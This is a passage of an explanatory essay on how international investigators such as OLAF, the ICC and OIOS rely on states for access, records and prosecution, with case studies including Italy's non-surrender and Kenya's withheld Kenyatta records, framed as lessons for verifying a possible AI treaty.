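# How international investigators depend on states to follow up confidential reports, and what that implies for verifying an AI treaty

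## The investigators, whom they investigate, and what happens to a confidential report

International investigators are offices, courts and panels that several states set up together to look into wrongdoing that a single government cannot investigate alone or would prefer not to investigate. Some trace stolen public money. Others look into war crimes, broken sanctions or how rulers treat their own people. Much of what they know comes from people who contact them quietly, such as an accountant who has seen false invoices. Such information is a confidential report if the investigators protect the person's identity or do not know it. The person is the source, a term that also covers witnesses who later support the report.

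Investigators can easily receive a confidential report, but they usually need a government's help to act on it, because premises, records, witnesses and suspects are all on some state's territory. That state is the host state. State cooperation is what the host state does at the investigators' request, such as letting inspectors in, handing over files, prosecuting or arresting.

Inspectors enforcing a treaty that limited the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would depend on states in the same way. If an engineer told them about a forbidden training run, they would need access to a data centre in a country whose government might not know about the run, or might have ordered it. No such inspectorate exists, so evidence on how these cases tend to turn out has to come from existing investigative bodies.

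### Who the investigators are

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF, after its French name) is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which founded it in 1999 and gave it independence in its investigations. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2013), since amended, sets its working rules. OLAF may investigate fraud, corruption and other illegal activity that harms the EU budget, as well as serious misconduct by people who work for EU institutions. *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System* explains that these investigations are administrative, so OLAF cannot bring a suspect before a court, impose a penalty or use force, and its recommendations at the end of a case are not binding. When it finds signs of a crime, it depends on a national prosecutor or the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) to bring charges. The EPPO is a separate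 body that can prosecute crimes against the EU budget in the member states that have joined it.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. States negotiated its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, and it took effect in 2002. The Court is not part of the UN. *International Criminal Court (ICC) and the Pursuit of Global Justice* (Askarisirchi, 2025) traces the Court's weaknesses to those negotiations. The Court can normally act only if the suspect's state, or the state where the crime took place, has ratified the Statute. Otherwise the UN Security Council has to refer the situation, as it did with Darfur in 2005. Even then, the Court may step in only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute. It has prosecutors, judges and a detention centre, but no police.

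The UN's investigators work in the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which the General Assembly created in 1994 to audit, inspect and investigate inside the organisation. OIOS investigates UN staff and contractors. It can read UN files and question UN employees, but it cannot search a home, compel a bank to produce statements or charge anyone with a crime. Its findings go to UN managers, who decide on discipline. Other organisations sometimes use its investigators too. In 2025, the committee that steers the ICC's assembly of member states was working out what to do when it received an OIOS fact-finding report (Assembly of States Parties, 2025, minutes).

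The UN mostly uses temporary bodies to investigate governments. The Human Rights Council, a group of 47 elected states, sets up commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions, each for one country or conflict, such as Syria in 2011 and North Korea in 2013. A few experts with a small staff collect testimony, judge whether a government or an armed group has violated human rights, and publish their findings. They cannot enter the country without its consent, which they often do not get.

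Sanctions panels answer to the Security Council. They monitor whether states, companies and individuals comply with the Council's arms embargoes and asset freezes. A panel asks governments for shipping and company records, examines seized cargo if the state holding it agrees, and reports to a committee of Council members. Only the committee or the Council can add a name to the sanctions list. Any permanent member of the Council can also end a panel's work by vetoing its renewal. Russia did this to the panel on North Korea in March 2024, and the panel's mandate ran out at the end of April.

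### One report, stage by stage

Suppose an employee of a training company anonymously reports to OLAF that a public agency has drafted the tender for an EU-funded contract so that only one bidder can win.

Investigators can receive reports without a state's help. OLAF may act on information from any third party, including anonymous information. In 2025 it received 4,961 pieces of information, ranging from short anonymous emails to full legal files from partner authorities (OLAF 2026).

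OLAF's staff then assess whether the matter falls within its mandate and whether there is "sufficient suspicion", and the Director-General decides whether to open a case. In 2025 OLAF made 1,142 of these preliminary assessments, which it calls selections, and opened 254 investigations. Both figures are counts for the year and do not follow one batch of reports, so they give only a rough idea of how few reports become cases.

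No state has to act during assessment, but a state may well hear about the report. OLAF may inform the national authorities concerned while it is deciding whether to open a case, and may pass the information to them if it decides not to. If the suspicion was sufficient but OLAF declined for another reason, such as a lack of resources, it must pass the information to those authorities or to the EU body concerned. When the information goes to an EU institution, OLAF must agree with that institution, where appropriate, on how to protect the source's confidentiality. The same paragraph of the EU regulation doesn't require this when the information goes to a member state, though general confidentiality rules still apply. The ICC prosecutor has less choice about informing states. On opening an investigation, the prosecutor must notify all ICC member states and any other state that would normally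 try the crimes, unless the Security Council referred the situation. The prosecutor may notify them confidentially and withhold details to protect people.

The investigators then need access, records and witnesses, which are hard to get without the state's help. OLAF can visit the training company, but if the company refuses entry, only national authorities can force it. State authorities also hold the tax and police files. Any of these bodies can talk to a willing witness, but they need a state's help to compel an unwilling outsider to talk.

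When an investigation ends, OLAF writes a report and refers the matter to whoever can act on it. In 2025 it issued 216 recommendations, of which 141 were financial (to recover money or withhold it), 46 administrative, 18 disciplinary and only 11 judicial. A judicial recommendation is non-binding advice to a national prosecutor to consider criminal proceedings.

The last stage is arrest or sanction, and OLAF has no power to enforce either. EU departments and national authorities recover the money, but slowly. Between 2016 and 2025 OLAF recommended the recovery of €8.3 billion, of which €5.9 billion has been recovered so far. On average, 55% of its financial recommendations are still in progress five years after it issues them, and 32% after ten years. Some debtors go bankrupt or disappear in the meantime. In a real case much like the imagined one, OLAF confirmed allegations it had received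 that a Spanish entity had tailored a tender for staff training to one supplier, and recommended the recovery of €266,000.

The other bodies pass through similar stages but need states at different points:

| Stage | OLAF | ICC | OIOS | UN human rights inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | No state needed | No state needed | No state needed | No state needed |
| Assessment | No, but OLAF may inform states | No, but the prosecutor usually has to notify states | No | No |
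| Access to premises | In the EU, when the company resists | Almost always | Only outside UN premises | Always |
| Records and witnesses | For official files and unwilling witnesses | For official files and unwilling witnesses | Only for outsiders and their records | For everything inside the country |
| Referral | A prosecutor decides whether to take the case | The Court has its own judges | Only for a criminal case | States decide whether to respond |
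| Arrest or sanction | For prosecution and much of the recovery | For every arrest | For prosecution, not for dismissal | For any consequence at all |

### Where the authority comes from

States appear less often in the table's OIOS column than in the others. OIOS can do more of an investigation without their help because most of the people it questions work for the UN, and an employer does not need a foreign government's permission to question its own employees.

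Investigators' authority over staff rests on employment rules. Every EU institution must require its staff to cooperate with OLAF and give it information, and OLAF may enter the institution's offices and consult its files unannounced. UN staff have a similar duty to answer investigators, and refusing is itself misconduct. But an employer can take away only the post, rank and pay it gave, and someone other than the investigator must decide to do so. From 2021 to 2025 OLAF issued 107 disciplinary recommendations, and the employing institutions reached decisions in 65 cases.

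Contractors and grant recipients commonly sign agreements with an audit clause, which lets auditors and investigators inspect their accounts. A firm that breaks the rules can lose future business. OLAF can recommend that the Commission exclude an entity from EU funding, and the UN can suspend a supplier or remove it from its register. EU law also directly requires companies to cooperate with OLAF.

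A contractor's failure to provide evidence can also count against it. OLAF investigated two linked companies in Norway that had claimed over €2.9 million for research projects. During its visit, they could not produce adequate records, so OLAF could not verify that they had incurred the costs. Because the companies had to justify the money, OLAF recommended recovering everything they had received, more than €2.2 million. This requirement works only on someone who has taken the money or wants more of it. A shell company that has already emptied its accounts has little to fear from exclusion.

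Investigators have only the authority over everybody else that states have given them by treaty or through the Security Council. A treaty binds the states that joined it. The Security Council can bind every UN member but doesn't always do so. When it referred Darfur to the ICC, it required Sudan and the other parties to the conflict to cooperate, but only urged other states to. A Human Rights Council resolution can create an inquiry, but it doesn't oblige any government to let the investigators in.

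A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities bars national courts from trying UN officials for what they say, write or do in their official capacity, and gives the most senior officials full diplomatic immunity. This is meant to stop governments from harassing UN staff through the courts, and it does not protect staff from OIOS investigations or dismissal. But if OIOS concludes that a procurement officer took bribes and a national prosecutor wants to bring charges, the prosecutor will normally need the Secretary-General either to waive the immunity or to confirm that it never covered the act. Under the convention, the Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive immunity when, in the Secretary-General's own judgment, it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

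So a state needs the UN's cooperation to try a UN staff member, and the UN depends on a state to imprison them. But only the home country can prosecute soldiers in peacekeeping contingents, and the UN can at most investigate them and send them home.

### From an organisation's own staff to the government itself

Most of these bodies investigate people and organisations rather than governments, although all of them are commonly described as watchdogs over governments. The difference matters to anyone who wants to borrow from their experience. OLAF and OIOS mainly investigate staff, contractors and recipients of funds. The ICC tries individuals, who may be heads of state, but not states. UN human rights inquiries do examine governments, and sanctions panels sometimes do.

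The subjects of investigations differ in how close they are to the host government. The organisation's own employees are the furthest from it. If an EU official in Brussels has hidden a second job, no government loses anything when OLAF finds out. Contractors and recipients of funds are closer. The host state often wants wrongdoers among them caught, though a large construction firm may have friends in a ministry. Next are private persons outside any contract, such as smugglers or militia leaders, and the state's attitude depends on whose side they are on. When the suspect is an official, the difficulty is of a different kind, because the decision to cooperate rests with the suspect's colleagues or with the suspect. When the subject is the government itself, investigators who request its cooperation are asking it to supply the evidence against it.

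A state has less reason to help further along this scale, because exposure harms the people in power rather than a stranger. A general who shells a town may also be carrying out government policy, whereas an embezzler acts against the government's interests. Refusing is also easier to excuse, since governments often cite national security to protect a general, which would be a less plausible reason to protect a training company.

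This scale has exceptions. Governments can be eager to help investigate their enemies. Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo both referred the situation on their own territory to the ICC while they were fighting rebels there. Conversely, a state may have money at stake in a case that appears to be about a private company. According to OLAF, when importers evade customs duties, the EU collects the missing sum either from the company or directly from the national budget. In a case OLAF closed in 2025, importers had evaded €322 million in duties by declaring a false origin for about 865,000 e-bikes brought in through the port of Piraeus. A finance ministry could reasonably be ambivalent about such a finding, since the state might have to pay the missing duties.

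OLAF's own work is also gradually moving along the scale. Under the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility, a €648 billion pandemic recovery fund, the Commission pays states themselves for reaching agreed milestones instead of reimbursing invoices. OLAF examined a Swedish broadband programme under this scheme and found that the count towards the target had initially included buildings that earlier investments had already connected. It also found that the authority in charge had no reliable database to show which ones. OLAF was checking a public authority's own count, though nothing suggests that Sweden obstructed the investigation. The Commission has proposed to pay out significant parts of the 2028–2034 budget in the same way.

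### The duty to cooperate with the ICC, and what follows a refusal

The ICC has the most developed rules for investigating officials and heads of state. States that have joined the Rome Statute must cooperate fully with the Court's investigations and prosecutions. They must have national procedures ready for every form of cooperation the Statute covers, so a gap in domestic law is no excuse. A state that runs into an obstacle is supposed to consult the Court. Members must cooperate whatever the suspect's rank. In 2024 the judges found Mongolia non-compliant for failing to arrest Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and rejected head-of-state immunity as a defence, as *Finding Under Art. 87(7) of the Rome Statute on the Non-Compliance* (2025) recounts. Under *Rome Statute Art. 87(5)*, the Court may only invite states outside the Statute to help, unless the Security Council has ordered them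 to.

If a member state's failure to comply with a request prevents the Court from doing its work, *Rome Statute Art. 87(7)* allows the judges to make a formal finding of non-compliance. They may then refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, in which all member states sit, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the situation to the Court in the first place. This matters for confidential reports because the judges can make a finding only after the Court has made a specific request, so by the time they rule, the state already knows what the Court was seeking.

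Finding that a state has broken its obligations and referring the matter are separate decisions, as a recent case against Italy illustrates. Italy arrested a Libyan suspect, Osama Elmasry Njeem, but failed to surrender him. On 17 October 2025, all three ICC judges found that Italy had broken its obligations (ICC, 2025). Two of them wanted to hear more about proceedings inside Italy before deciding on a referral, while Judge Flores Liera would have referred the matter at once.

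Three months later the ICC's *Decision to refer Italy’s non-compliance with a request for cooperation* (2026) settled the question by two votes to one, with Judge Motoc dissenting. The majority repeated an earlier appeal ruling that a finding of non-compliance does not automatically lead to a referral. A referral is meant to obtain cooperation, so the judges consider whether outside bodies could help, whether a referral would give the state an incentive to cooperate, whether further talks would do more good, and whether someone else, such as a regional organisation, has more leverage.

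Italy had told the Court that it meant to cooperate, but "within the framework of national security interests" and of its constitution, its domestic law and its geopolitical position. It also reported that its parliament had dismissed the case against two ministers and an under-secretary, on the ground that they had been protecting state interests. The majority concluded that it was not clear that Italy would be able and willing to surrender a suspect if the same thing happened again that day. The judges contrasted Italy with South Africa, which had failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2015. South Africa's courts had ruled against the government, which then dropped its appeal, and the judges took this as acceptance of its duty to cooperate.

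The Assembly of States Parties' responses to non-cooperation are diplomatic rather than judicial. After a referral, its *Assembly procedures relating to non-cooperation* (2011) provide for an open letter from the Assembly's president asking for the state's views within two weeks at most. The state's representative may then be called to a meeting with the Bureau, the Assembly's steering committee, followed by a public meeting, a report to the full Assembly and perhaps a resolution. The president may also approach the state quietly before any referral, when an arrest is still possible. The members later revised the procedures (Assembly of States Parties, 2024), but the Statute gives the Assembly no power to fine a member for refusing to cooperate. A member can lose its vote for falling two years behind on its dues, but not for ignoring an arrest warrant.

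Italy's case has moved at the usual pace. The Court's presidency passed the decision on within three days, the Bureau invited Italy to a meeting on 1 April 2026, and a report is due at the Assembly's next session, according to Courtroom Mail's *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Italy’s non-compliance* (2026). That session runs from 30 November to 7 December 2026, almost two years after Italy let the suspect go.

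Askarisirchi calls the Assembly's role largely performative and proposes financial penalties, among other reforms. The criticism is hard to dispute on the public record. Human Rights Watch's *Italy, Hungary’s Snub of ICC Arrests Should Be a Wake-Up Call* (2026) notes that Italy was the second EU member the judges had referred in under a year. The first was Hungary, which had not arrested Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, during a visit in April 2025. Hungary was already withdrawing from the Court when the judges referred it that July. It has since reversed its decision to leave. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change in *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026), but there is little basis for crediting the referral. Successful quiet pressure may leave no public trace, so the visible failures probably make the system look somewhat worse than it is.

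If an EU member state does not help with an OLAF inspection, the Commission may use EU law to recover the funds that the inspection concerned. The ICC lacks this leverage because it pays its members no money that it could reclaim.

States can also put pressure on the Court. The United States, which never ratified the Statute, first sanctioned elected officials of the ICC and then, on 9 October 2026, the institution as a whole (Anderson, *US sanctions*, 2026). The Assembly was due to take up Italy's failure to cooperate at its 2026 session, which it had planned to hold at UN headquarters in New York. In September the Bureau moved the session to The Hague because of the sanctions on Court officials and visa restrictions on some delegations (ICC, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties to be held*, 2026).

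## Getting into premises and obtaining records

The anonymous employee in the tender case can tell OLAF that an agency drafted the tender for a single bidder. To prove it, OLAF needs the drafts, emails and payment records, many of which are in the training company's offices. OLAF gets them mainly through on-the-spot checks, inspections at the premises of a company or other recipient of EU money. How much of a check OLAF can do by itself depends mostly on whether the company lets the inspectors in.

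### When the company cooperates

First, OLAF's Director-General issues a written authorisation. It identifies the inspectors and sets out the subject and purpose of the investigation, its legal basis and the powers the inspectors may use. EU law alone governs this step.

OLAF then contacts the member state. The 2013 regulation of the European Parliament and Council requires each state to designate an anti-fraud coordination service, an office that arranges help from the competent national authority. OLAF had previously found it hard to work out which authority that was, according to *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System*. A 1996 regulation, which still fills gaps in the newer one, requires OLAF to tell the national authorities in good time what it plans to inspect and why. OLAF must prepare the inspection in close cooperation with them, and their officials may take part.

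EU law creates these duties, but each state decides how to organise its coordination service and what powers to give it. *Learning Lessons*, an article on the Commission's 2017 evaluation of the regulation, notes that OLAF gets uneven support as a result. The state also normally hears about a check before the company does. This could be awkward in the training case, because a public agency wrote the tender.

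The inspectors may arrive at the company unannounced. They show their authorisation and explain the procedure, the company's rights and its duty to cooperate. The company may call a lawyer, but the inspectors need to accept only a short delay. The company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if OLAF can later use them as evidence against it, but it does not have to make self-incriminating statements. OLAF can also take statements during a check without the notice it normally has to give before an interview, which is 24 hours for a witness and ten working days for a suspect.

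As long as the company submits to the check, EU law alone governs what the inspectors may see and copy, including data on its servers and work computers. National law also applies to personal devices that employees use for work. If a sales manager discussed the tender on a personal phone, OLAF needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the contents are relevant before it may inspect the phone, and it may inspect it only to the extent that the country's own inspectors could.

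Until the EU amended the regulation in 2020, that restriction applied to all data. OLAF's inspectors had the same access as national administrative inspectors, who in many countries had very little. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the application of Regulation (EU, EURATOM) No 883/2013* (2017) reports what member states told OLAF in a 2015 survey. In about a third of them, administrative investigators had no access to electronic communications. In another third, they needed permission from a court or another authority. In the rest, they could obtain the data themselves, in some cases only if the company agreed.

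### When the company refuses

Under the regulation, a company resists a check if it refuses access, conceals information or stops the inspectors from doing anything else the check requires. OLAF's inspectors cannot force their way in, so they have to ask the national authorities for help, including the police where appropriate. Those authorities then follow national procedure and have to apply for a court's permission if national law requires it. EU law obliges the state to provide the necessary help without undue delay, but the means available depend on national law.

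The 2015 survey found that in about half of the member states, the authorities could use coercive powers on OLAF's behalf in both revenue cases (mainly customs duties) and expenditure cases (grants and other payments). In the other half, they could do so in only one kind of case or in neither. A company suspected of misusing a grant could therefore keep OLAF out in some member states, and no authority there could force it to let OLAF in.

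Suppose the training company turns the inspectors away late in the afternoon, and its director keeps the tender drafts at home. According to *Learning Lessons*, the Dutch authorities at the time could not use criminal-law powers to support an administrative check. They could not seal the office overnight to stop anyone from removing files, and they could not enter the director's home. The Italian authorities could use criminal-law powers and do both, under certain conditions. So OLAF might find the drafts in Italy and miss them in the Netherlands, even if the report and the fraud were identical. Either country may have changed its rules since, but the 2020 amendment did not require them to. It left national law to govern how authorities treat companies that resist.

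The Commission's evaluation concluded that these differences can delay investigations and make them less complete. Its outside consultants held 160 interviews and surveyed about 170 people, roughly a third of whom worked for OLAF. Both OLAF's staff and its partners named the references to national law as the main obstacle to effective checks. This is good evidence of a real problem, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how many cases OLAF has lost because of it. For confidentiality reasons, the consultants could not read individual case files, so they could not link results to particular investigations or rules.

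### Records that the company does not hold

Third parties hold some of the evidence. In 2017 OLAF could read the bank statements a company kept on its premises, but it had no power of its own to obtain them from the bank. The Commission's evaluation gives the example of a fraudster who writes to an EU institution on a contractor's letterhead, announcing a new account number. OLAF had to rely on a member state to find out who owned the account.

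Since 2020, national authorities have had to give OLAF information from their central registers of bank accounts, which show who holds each account. They must also provide transaction records when these are strictly necessary for the investigation. OLAF has to explain in writing why each request is appropriate and proportionate, and it gets the data under the same conditions that apply to the country's own authorities. This makes it easier for OLAF to trace money, but it has to tell a national authority whose accounts it is looking into.

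The same is true of tax files, police files and other official documents. National authorities once had to share them with OLAF only as far as national law allowed, but now must do so unless national law prevents it. Disclosure is now the default, although a state with strict tax secrecy rules can still refuse.

Outside the EU, OLAF can carry out checks only under a cooperation agreement or another legal instrument that covers the country. This requirement is becoming more important, as OLAF reports that in 2025 it had significantly more investigations into money the EU institutions pay out directly in non-EU countries.

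### Inspectors who can fine

National law does not have to constrain EU inspectors this much. The Commission's Directorate-General for Competition, which investigates cartels, also inspects companies across the EU, and EU law defines almost all of its powers. Its inspectors can seal offices and filing cabinets for as long as the inspection requires. They can also search the homes of directors and staff if a national court authorises it, the suspected violation is serious, and they reasonably suspect that relevant business records are there.

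These inspectors cannot use force either, and they too notify the national authorities before they arrive. But the Commission can fine a company that obstructs them, by up to 1% of its annual turnover. In 2008 it fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million because someone had broken a seal during an inspection. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. A large company therefore has a reason to let the inspectors in even if no police officer accompanies them.

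*Learning Lessons* draws on a study led by Utrecht University, which suggested giving OLAF powers defined wholly by EU law and the power to fine companies that do not cooperate. *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System* asks why the EU gives its authorities such different powers. The EU's securities regulator, for example, can obtain telephone and data traffic records directly, but OLAF can't. The differences might reflect each authority's needs or a concern for fundamental rights, or they might just result from separate negotiations.

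Fines would probably help OLAF less than they help the competition inspectors. Cartels often involve established companies with turnover to lose, whereas some of OLAF's suspects are shell companies that can close before they are fined. Grant recipients already risk repaying money they can't account for. Fines would make the most difference with solvent companies that receive no EU money, such as importers suspected of evading customs duties.

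### The 2020 amendment and the current review

The EU has not given OLAF the power to fine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2223* (2020), which amended the 2013 rules, states that it addresses the clearest findings of the evaluation without changing OLAF's mandate or powers. It mainly settled which law applies, following the EU General Court's 2018 judgment in a case brought by a company called Sigma Orionis. It also introduced the rules on bank data and personal devices and an explicit duty for companies to cooperate with OLAF, and it spelled out what the coordination services have to do.

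This makes checks simpler and more uniform across the EU for companies with nothing to hide. But a company can still bring the check under national law by refusing entry, which leaves OLAF in much the same position as in 2017.

The Commission is reviewing the whole system again. In July 2025 it published a white paper on all the EU bodies that deal with fraud, including OLAF, the EPPO and Europol. According to BETKONEXT's *D4.2 Policy brief* (2026), from an EU-funded research project, the white paper names four areas for reform: prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution, and the recovery of money. On 18 September 2026 the Commission adopted a new evaluation of the OLAF regulation, which found the regulation "broadly fit for purpose" with some room for improvement (OLAF, 2026). This doesn't suggest that the Commission sees an urgent need for new inspection powers.

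A revision is still possible. OLAF's Director-General, Petr Klement, wrote in the office's annual report that the regulation might be reviewed together with the legal bases of some of OLAF's partners. The 2020 amendment gives the Commission two years from the evaluation, which would be until September 2028, to make a comprehensive proposal if it considers one appropriate. The European Parliament has adopted a resolution on protecting EU funds after 2027, by 552 votes to 9 with 101 abstentions, according to the automated vote tracker Votemap's *Protecting EU funds from fraud after 2027*. The resolution does not bind the Commission.

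### Inside the EU's own institutions

OLAF needs much less help when the records belong to an EU institution, since it can enter the offices unannounced, consult and copy the files, and take custody of anything that might disappear. If the suspect in the tender case were a Commission official, OLAF could do all of this without first notifying any government.

The institution can still hinder an investigation. OLAF has to inform it when investigators work on its premises or request its files. OLAF must also tell it when a member of staff may be a suspect, although the Director-General can postpone this in exceptional cases. Each institution adopts its own decision on how internal investigations work, and by 2017 there were more than 60 such decisions, with different rules on how far staff must cooperate. The European Parliament's arrangement with OLAF required 48 hours' notice before OLAF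 entered its premises, although the regulation gave OLAF a right to unannounced access. Institutions also disagreed about whether OLAF could enter the offices of their members, such as elected members of the Parliament.

This still seems to be an issue. In the annual report for 2025, Klement called access to information and the ability to inspect premises "indispensable" for internal investigations. An institution may want to protect its senior members for much the same reasons that a government protects its ministers, but unlike a government, it has no police or courts of its own.

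### How the ICC asks for records

The ICC has no equivalent of an on-the-spot check. If the prosecutor wants a suspect's bank statements, he or she normally asks the government of the country where the bank is. Article 93 of the Rome Statute requires member states, on request, to provide official records and other documents, carry out searches and seizures, allow the examination of sites such as mass graves, take evidence from witnesses, and trace or freeze assets. National officials do this work under national procedures, although the prosecutor can ask for the Court's staff to be present.

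When the ICC's prosecutor asks a government for help, the request must summarize the facts behind it, give the reasons for it and describe the person or place concerned in as much detail as possible. The government must keep the request confidential, except where carrying it out requires disclosure. The prosecutor therefore has to tell a government that may employ the suspect what the investigation is looking for, whereas OLAF can reach a company before the company knows what OLAF is looking for.

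If a request would violate a fundamental principle of a state's law, the state must consult the Court, which may have to modify the request. If responding immediately would interfere with a domestic case, the state can postpone its response for an agreed period. But a member state may refuse outright to hand over documents only on grounds of national security.

Article 72 governs the national security exception, and much of it sets out ways to avoid a refusal. The state must first seek a compromise with the prosecutor, the defence and the judges. It might provide a summary or a redacted copy, or show the documents to the judges in a closed hearing, or the Court might find the same information elsewhere. If none of this works, the state must give specific reasons for refusing, unless giving them would harm its security.

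If the judges consider the evidence relevant and necessary for deciding guilt or innocence, they can ask for more consultations. They can also conclude that the state is misusing the exception and refer it under Article 87(7), the non-compliance procedure. But when the prosecutor has asked for the documents through a cooperation request, the judges cannot order the state to hand them over. The only remedy that affects the trial itself is an inference the judges may draw about the fact the documents would have shown. This is of limited use to a prosecutor, because judges who have to presume innocence can hardly treat a government's silence as proof of a defendant's guilt.

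Two other provisions let the prosecutor work directly inside a country. Article 99(4) covers steps that need no compulsion. The prosecutor may interview a willing witness, without the national authorities present if that is essential to carrying out the interview, and may examine a public place without altering it. So a former bank employee could describe the suspect's accounts with no official in the room, but the prosecutor could not enter the bank and copy the statements.

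Even here, the state will usually know that something is happening. If the crimes took place on its territory and the judges have ruled that the Court may hear the case, the prosecutor must first hold "all possible consultations" with it. In other cases, the prosecutor must consult the state and respect any reasonable conditions it sets. A government that wanted to watch the witnesses could learn a lot from those consultations.

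Article 57(3)(d) goes further. It lets the judges authorise the prosecutor to take specific investigative steps without a state's cooperation, but only if the state is clearly unable to carry out a request because no competent authority is available. That might apply if a civil war had closed the courts in the region where the records were, but not if a state has working courts and registries and chooses not to use them.

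### The request for Uhuru Kenyatta's records

Kenya had working courts and registries. After its disputed presidential election in December 2007, violence killed more than 1,100 people. In January 2012 ICC judges sent Uhuru Kenyatta, then deputy prime minister, to trial for crimes against humanity. The prosecution alleged he had helped organise and pay for attacks by the Mungiki, a criminal organisation, on perceived opposition supporters. Kenyatta denied this.

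Because the payments were central to the allegation, the prosecution wanted to see where Kenyatta's money had gone. Bank and phone records could have supported or undermined the accusation without anyone having to testify. In April 2012 the prosecution asked Kenya for his financial and other records. Less than a year later, Kenyatta won the presidential election and became head of the government that had to produce evidence that might convict him.

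In November 2013 the prosecution still did not have the records, and it asked the judges to find that Kenya had not complied. The following month it told them it no longer had enough evidence to go to trial, after one important witness withdrew and another admitted to lying. In March 2014 the judges postponed the trial until October, mainly to give Kenya a further, limited chance to provide the records.

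The prosecution then sent a revised request for eight kinds of records covering mid-2007 to late 2010: companies Kenyatta had an interest in, land transfers, tax returns, vehicles, bank accounts, foreign transactions, telephone use and intelligence files. Kenya objected that the request was too broad and vague. In July 2014 the judges rejected this objection and found the request sufficiently specific, relevant and necessary.

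Kenya did provide some material, including bank statements and vehicle registration details, but the prosecution considered most of the response incomplete. At a hearing in October 2014, Kenya's attorney general, Githu Muigai, insisted that the government was cooperating as far as it could. He said, for example, that officials could not find Kenyatta's companies without their names or look for his phone records without his numbers, and that the prosecution needed to supply both. President Kenyatta was best placed to provide this information, but as a defendant he had the right to remain silent. He appeared before the Court the next day, after temporarily handing his powers to his deputy, and was the first sitting head of state to do so.

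Muigai's objections had some basis. Registries have limitations, and a prosecutor who asks for every company in which someone has an interest is asking officials to do some of the investigating. But a government that wanted to find its president's companies could presumably have done so. A partial response like this is harder to deal with than a refusal, because the judges have to examine the government's explanation for each missing document while the trial is on hold.

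On 3 December 2014 the judges ruled that Kenya had fallen short of good-faith cooperation, and that this had damaged the prosecution's ability to investigate and their own ability to establish the truth, but they declined to refer Kenya to the Assembly of States Parties. The same day they refused to postpone the trial further, and gave the prosecution a week either to show that its evidence had improved or to withdraw the charges. The prosecution withdrew them two days later, and the judges formally closed the case in March 2015.

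The judges had some reason to treat the two questions differently. Kenyatta had a right to a trial within a reasonable time, and the judges had already criticised the prosecution for investigating too slowly. Nobody outside the Kenyan government knows whether the missing records would have supported the charges. But a government's failure to produce evidence helped to end the case against its own president. Missing records counted against the two Norwegian companies that OLAF investigated, but in a criminal trial they usually help the defendant, because the prosecution has to prove its case.

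The prosecution appealed against the decision not to refer Kenya, and in August 2015 the appeal judges sent the matter back to the trial judges. The appeal judges held that the trial judges had confused the criminal case against Kenyatta with the proceedings on Kenya's cooperation, and had not properly ruled on whether Kenya had failed to comply. On 19 September 2016 the trial judges formally found that Kenya had not complied and referred it to the Assembly. By then, more than four years had passed since the first request for the records, and the case they were requested for had been closed for eighteen months.

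## Handing the case to national prosecutors

The ICC never obtained all of Kenyatta's records, but it had its own prosecutor and judges. OLAF and OIOS have neither. Even if OLAF proved that an official had taken a bribe to rig the tender, it would need an outside prosecutor to bring charges.

### What a judicial recommendation obliges anyone to do

Neither the EU nor the UN has a criminal court that tries fraud by its staff or contractors, so those cases go to national courts. Criminal suspects usually have stronger rights than people under administrative investigation, and a court may exclude evidence from OLAF or OIOS if the investigators did not respect those rights.

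A national prosecutor who receives an OLAF report with a judicial recommendation is free to do nothing. The European Commission (2018), proposing changes to OLAF's rules, acknowledged that there were "no guarantees" that a criminal investigation would follow. Under the 2013 regulation of the European Parliament and Council, a state has to tell OLAF on request what action it has taken, if any, so it can meet this duty by replying that it has taken none.

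The regulation makes OLAF's report admissible in a criminal trial on the same terms as a report by the country's own administrative inspectors. If courts there rarely rely on such reports, the prosecutor may have to interview the same witnesses and request the same bank statements again, perhaps years after the events.

Prosecutors can have good reasons to decline a case. A badly run tender may be irregular without anyone having intended to defraud the EU, and the time limit for bringing charges may have passed. Sometimes prosecutors are already investigating, and the Prosecution Service of Hungary has complained that OLAF repeatedly recommends proceedings in such cases.

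### From 145 recommendations to 27 indictments

Between 2021 and 2025 OLAF issued 145 judicial recommendations. National authorities reached decisions on 73 of them and brought an indictment in 27. OLAF gives the indictment rate as 37% because it counts only the recommendations that received a decision; the rate is 19% across all recommendations.

The gap exists because authorities have yet to decide on 72 of the recommendations, almost exactly half. If prosecutors charge nobody in those cases, the share of recommendations that lead to charges will stay at 19%. If they bring charges in all of them, it will reach 68%. The final share will probably be nearer the bottom of that range, because a prosecutor who would rather not explain a dismissal can leave a file open until the time limit runs out. But some of the recommendations are recent, and complex fraud cases take years even when everybody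 is trying. Fewer cases will end in a conviction than in an indictment, because an indictment only starts a trial.

The rate varies widely by country. It is 70% in Poland, 64% in Slovakia and 60% in Hungary, compared with 29% in Romania, 25% in Italy and 20% in France. In nine countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, it is zero.

These figures are based on too few cases to rank countries. The rates are consistent with a total of 27 indictments only if Poland brought seven from ten decisions, Slovakia seven from eleven and Hungary three from five, with one or two in each of the other countries that brought any. Croatia's 100% must then be a single case. Bulgaria's zero represents five cases that the authorities dropped and one still pending, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Brings No Charges on EU Anti-Fraud Office Recommendations Since 2021* (2026).

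### The Elios street lights

Elios Innovatív, a Hungarian company, modernised street lighting in towns across the country between 2011 and 2015, in projects that the EU and Hungary jointly funded. István Tiborcz sat on its board from 2009 to 2014 and owned part of it until 2015. In 2013 he married the daughter of Viktor Orbán, then prime minister. These dates come from Reuters' *Hungarian prosecutors reopen EU funds case linked to Orban’s son-in-law* (2026).

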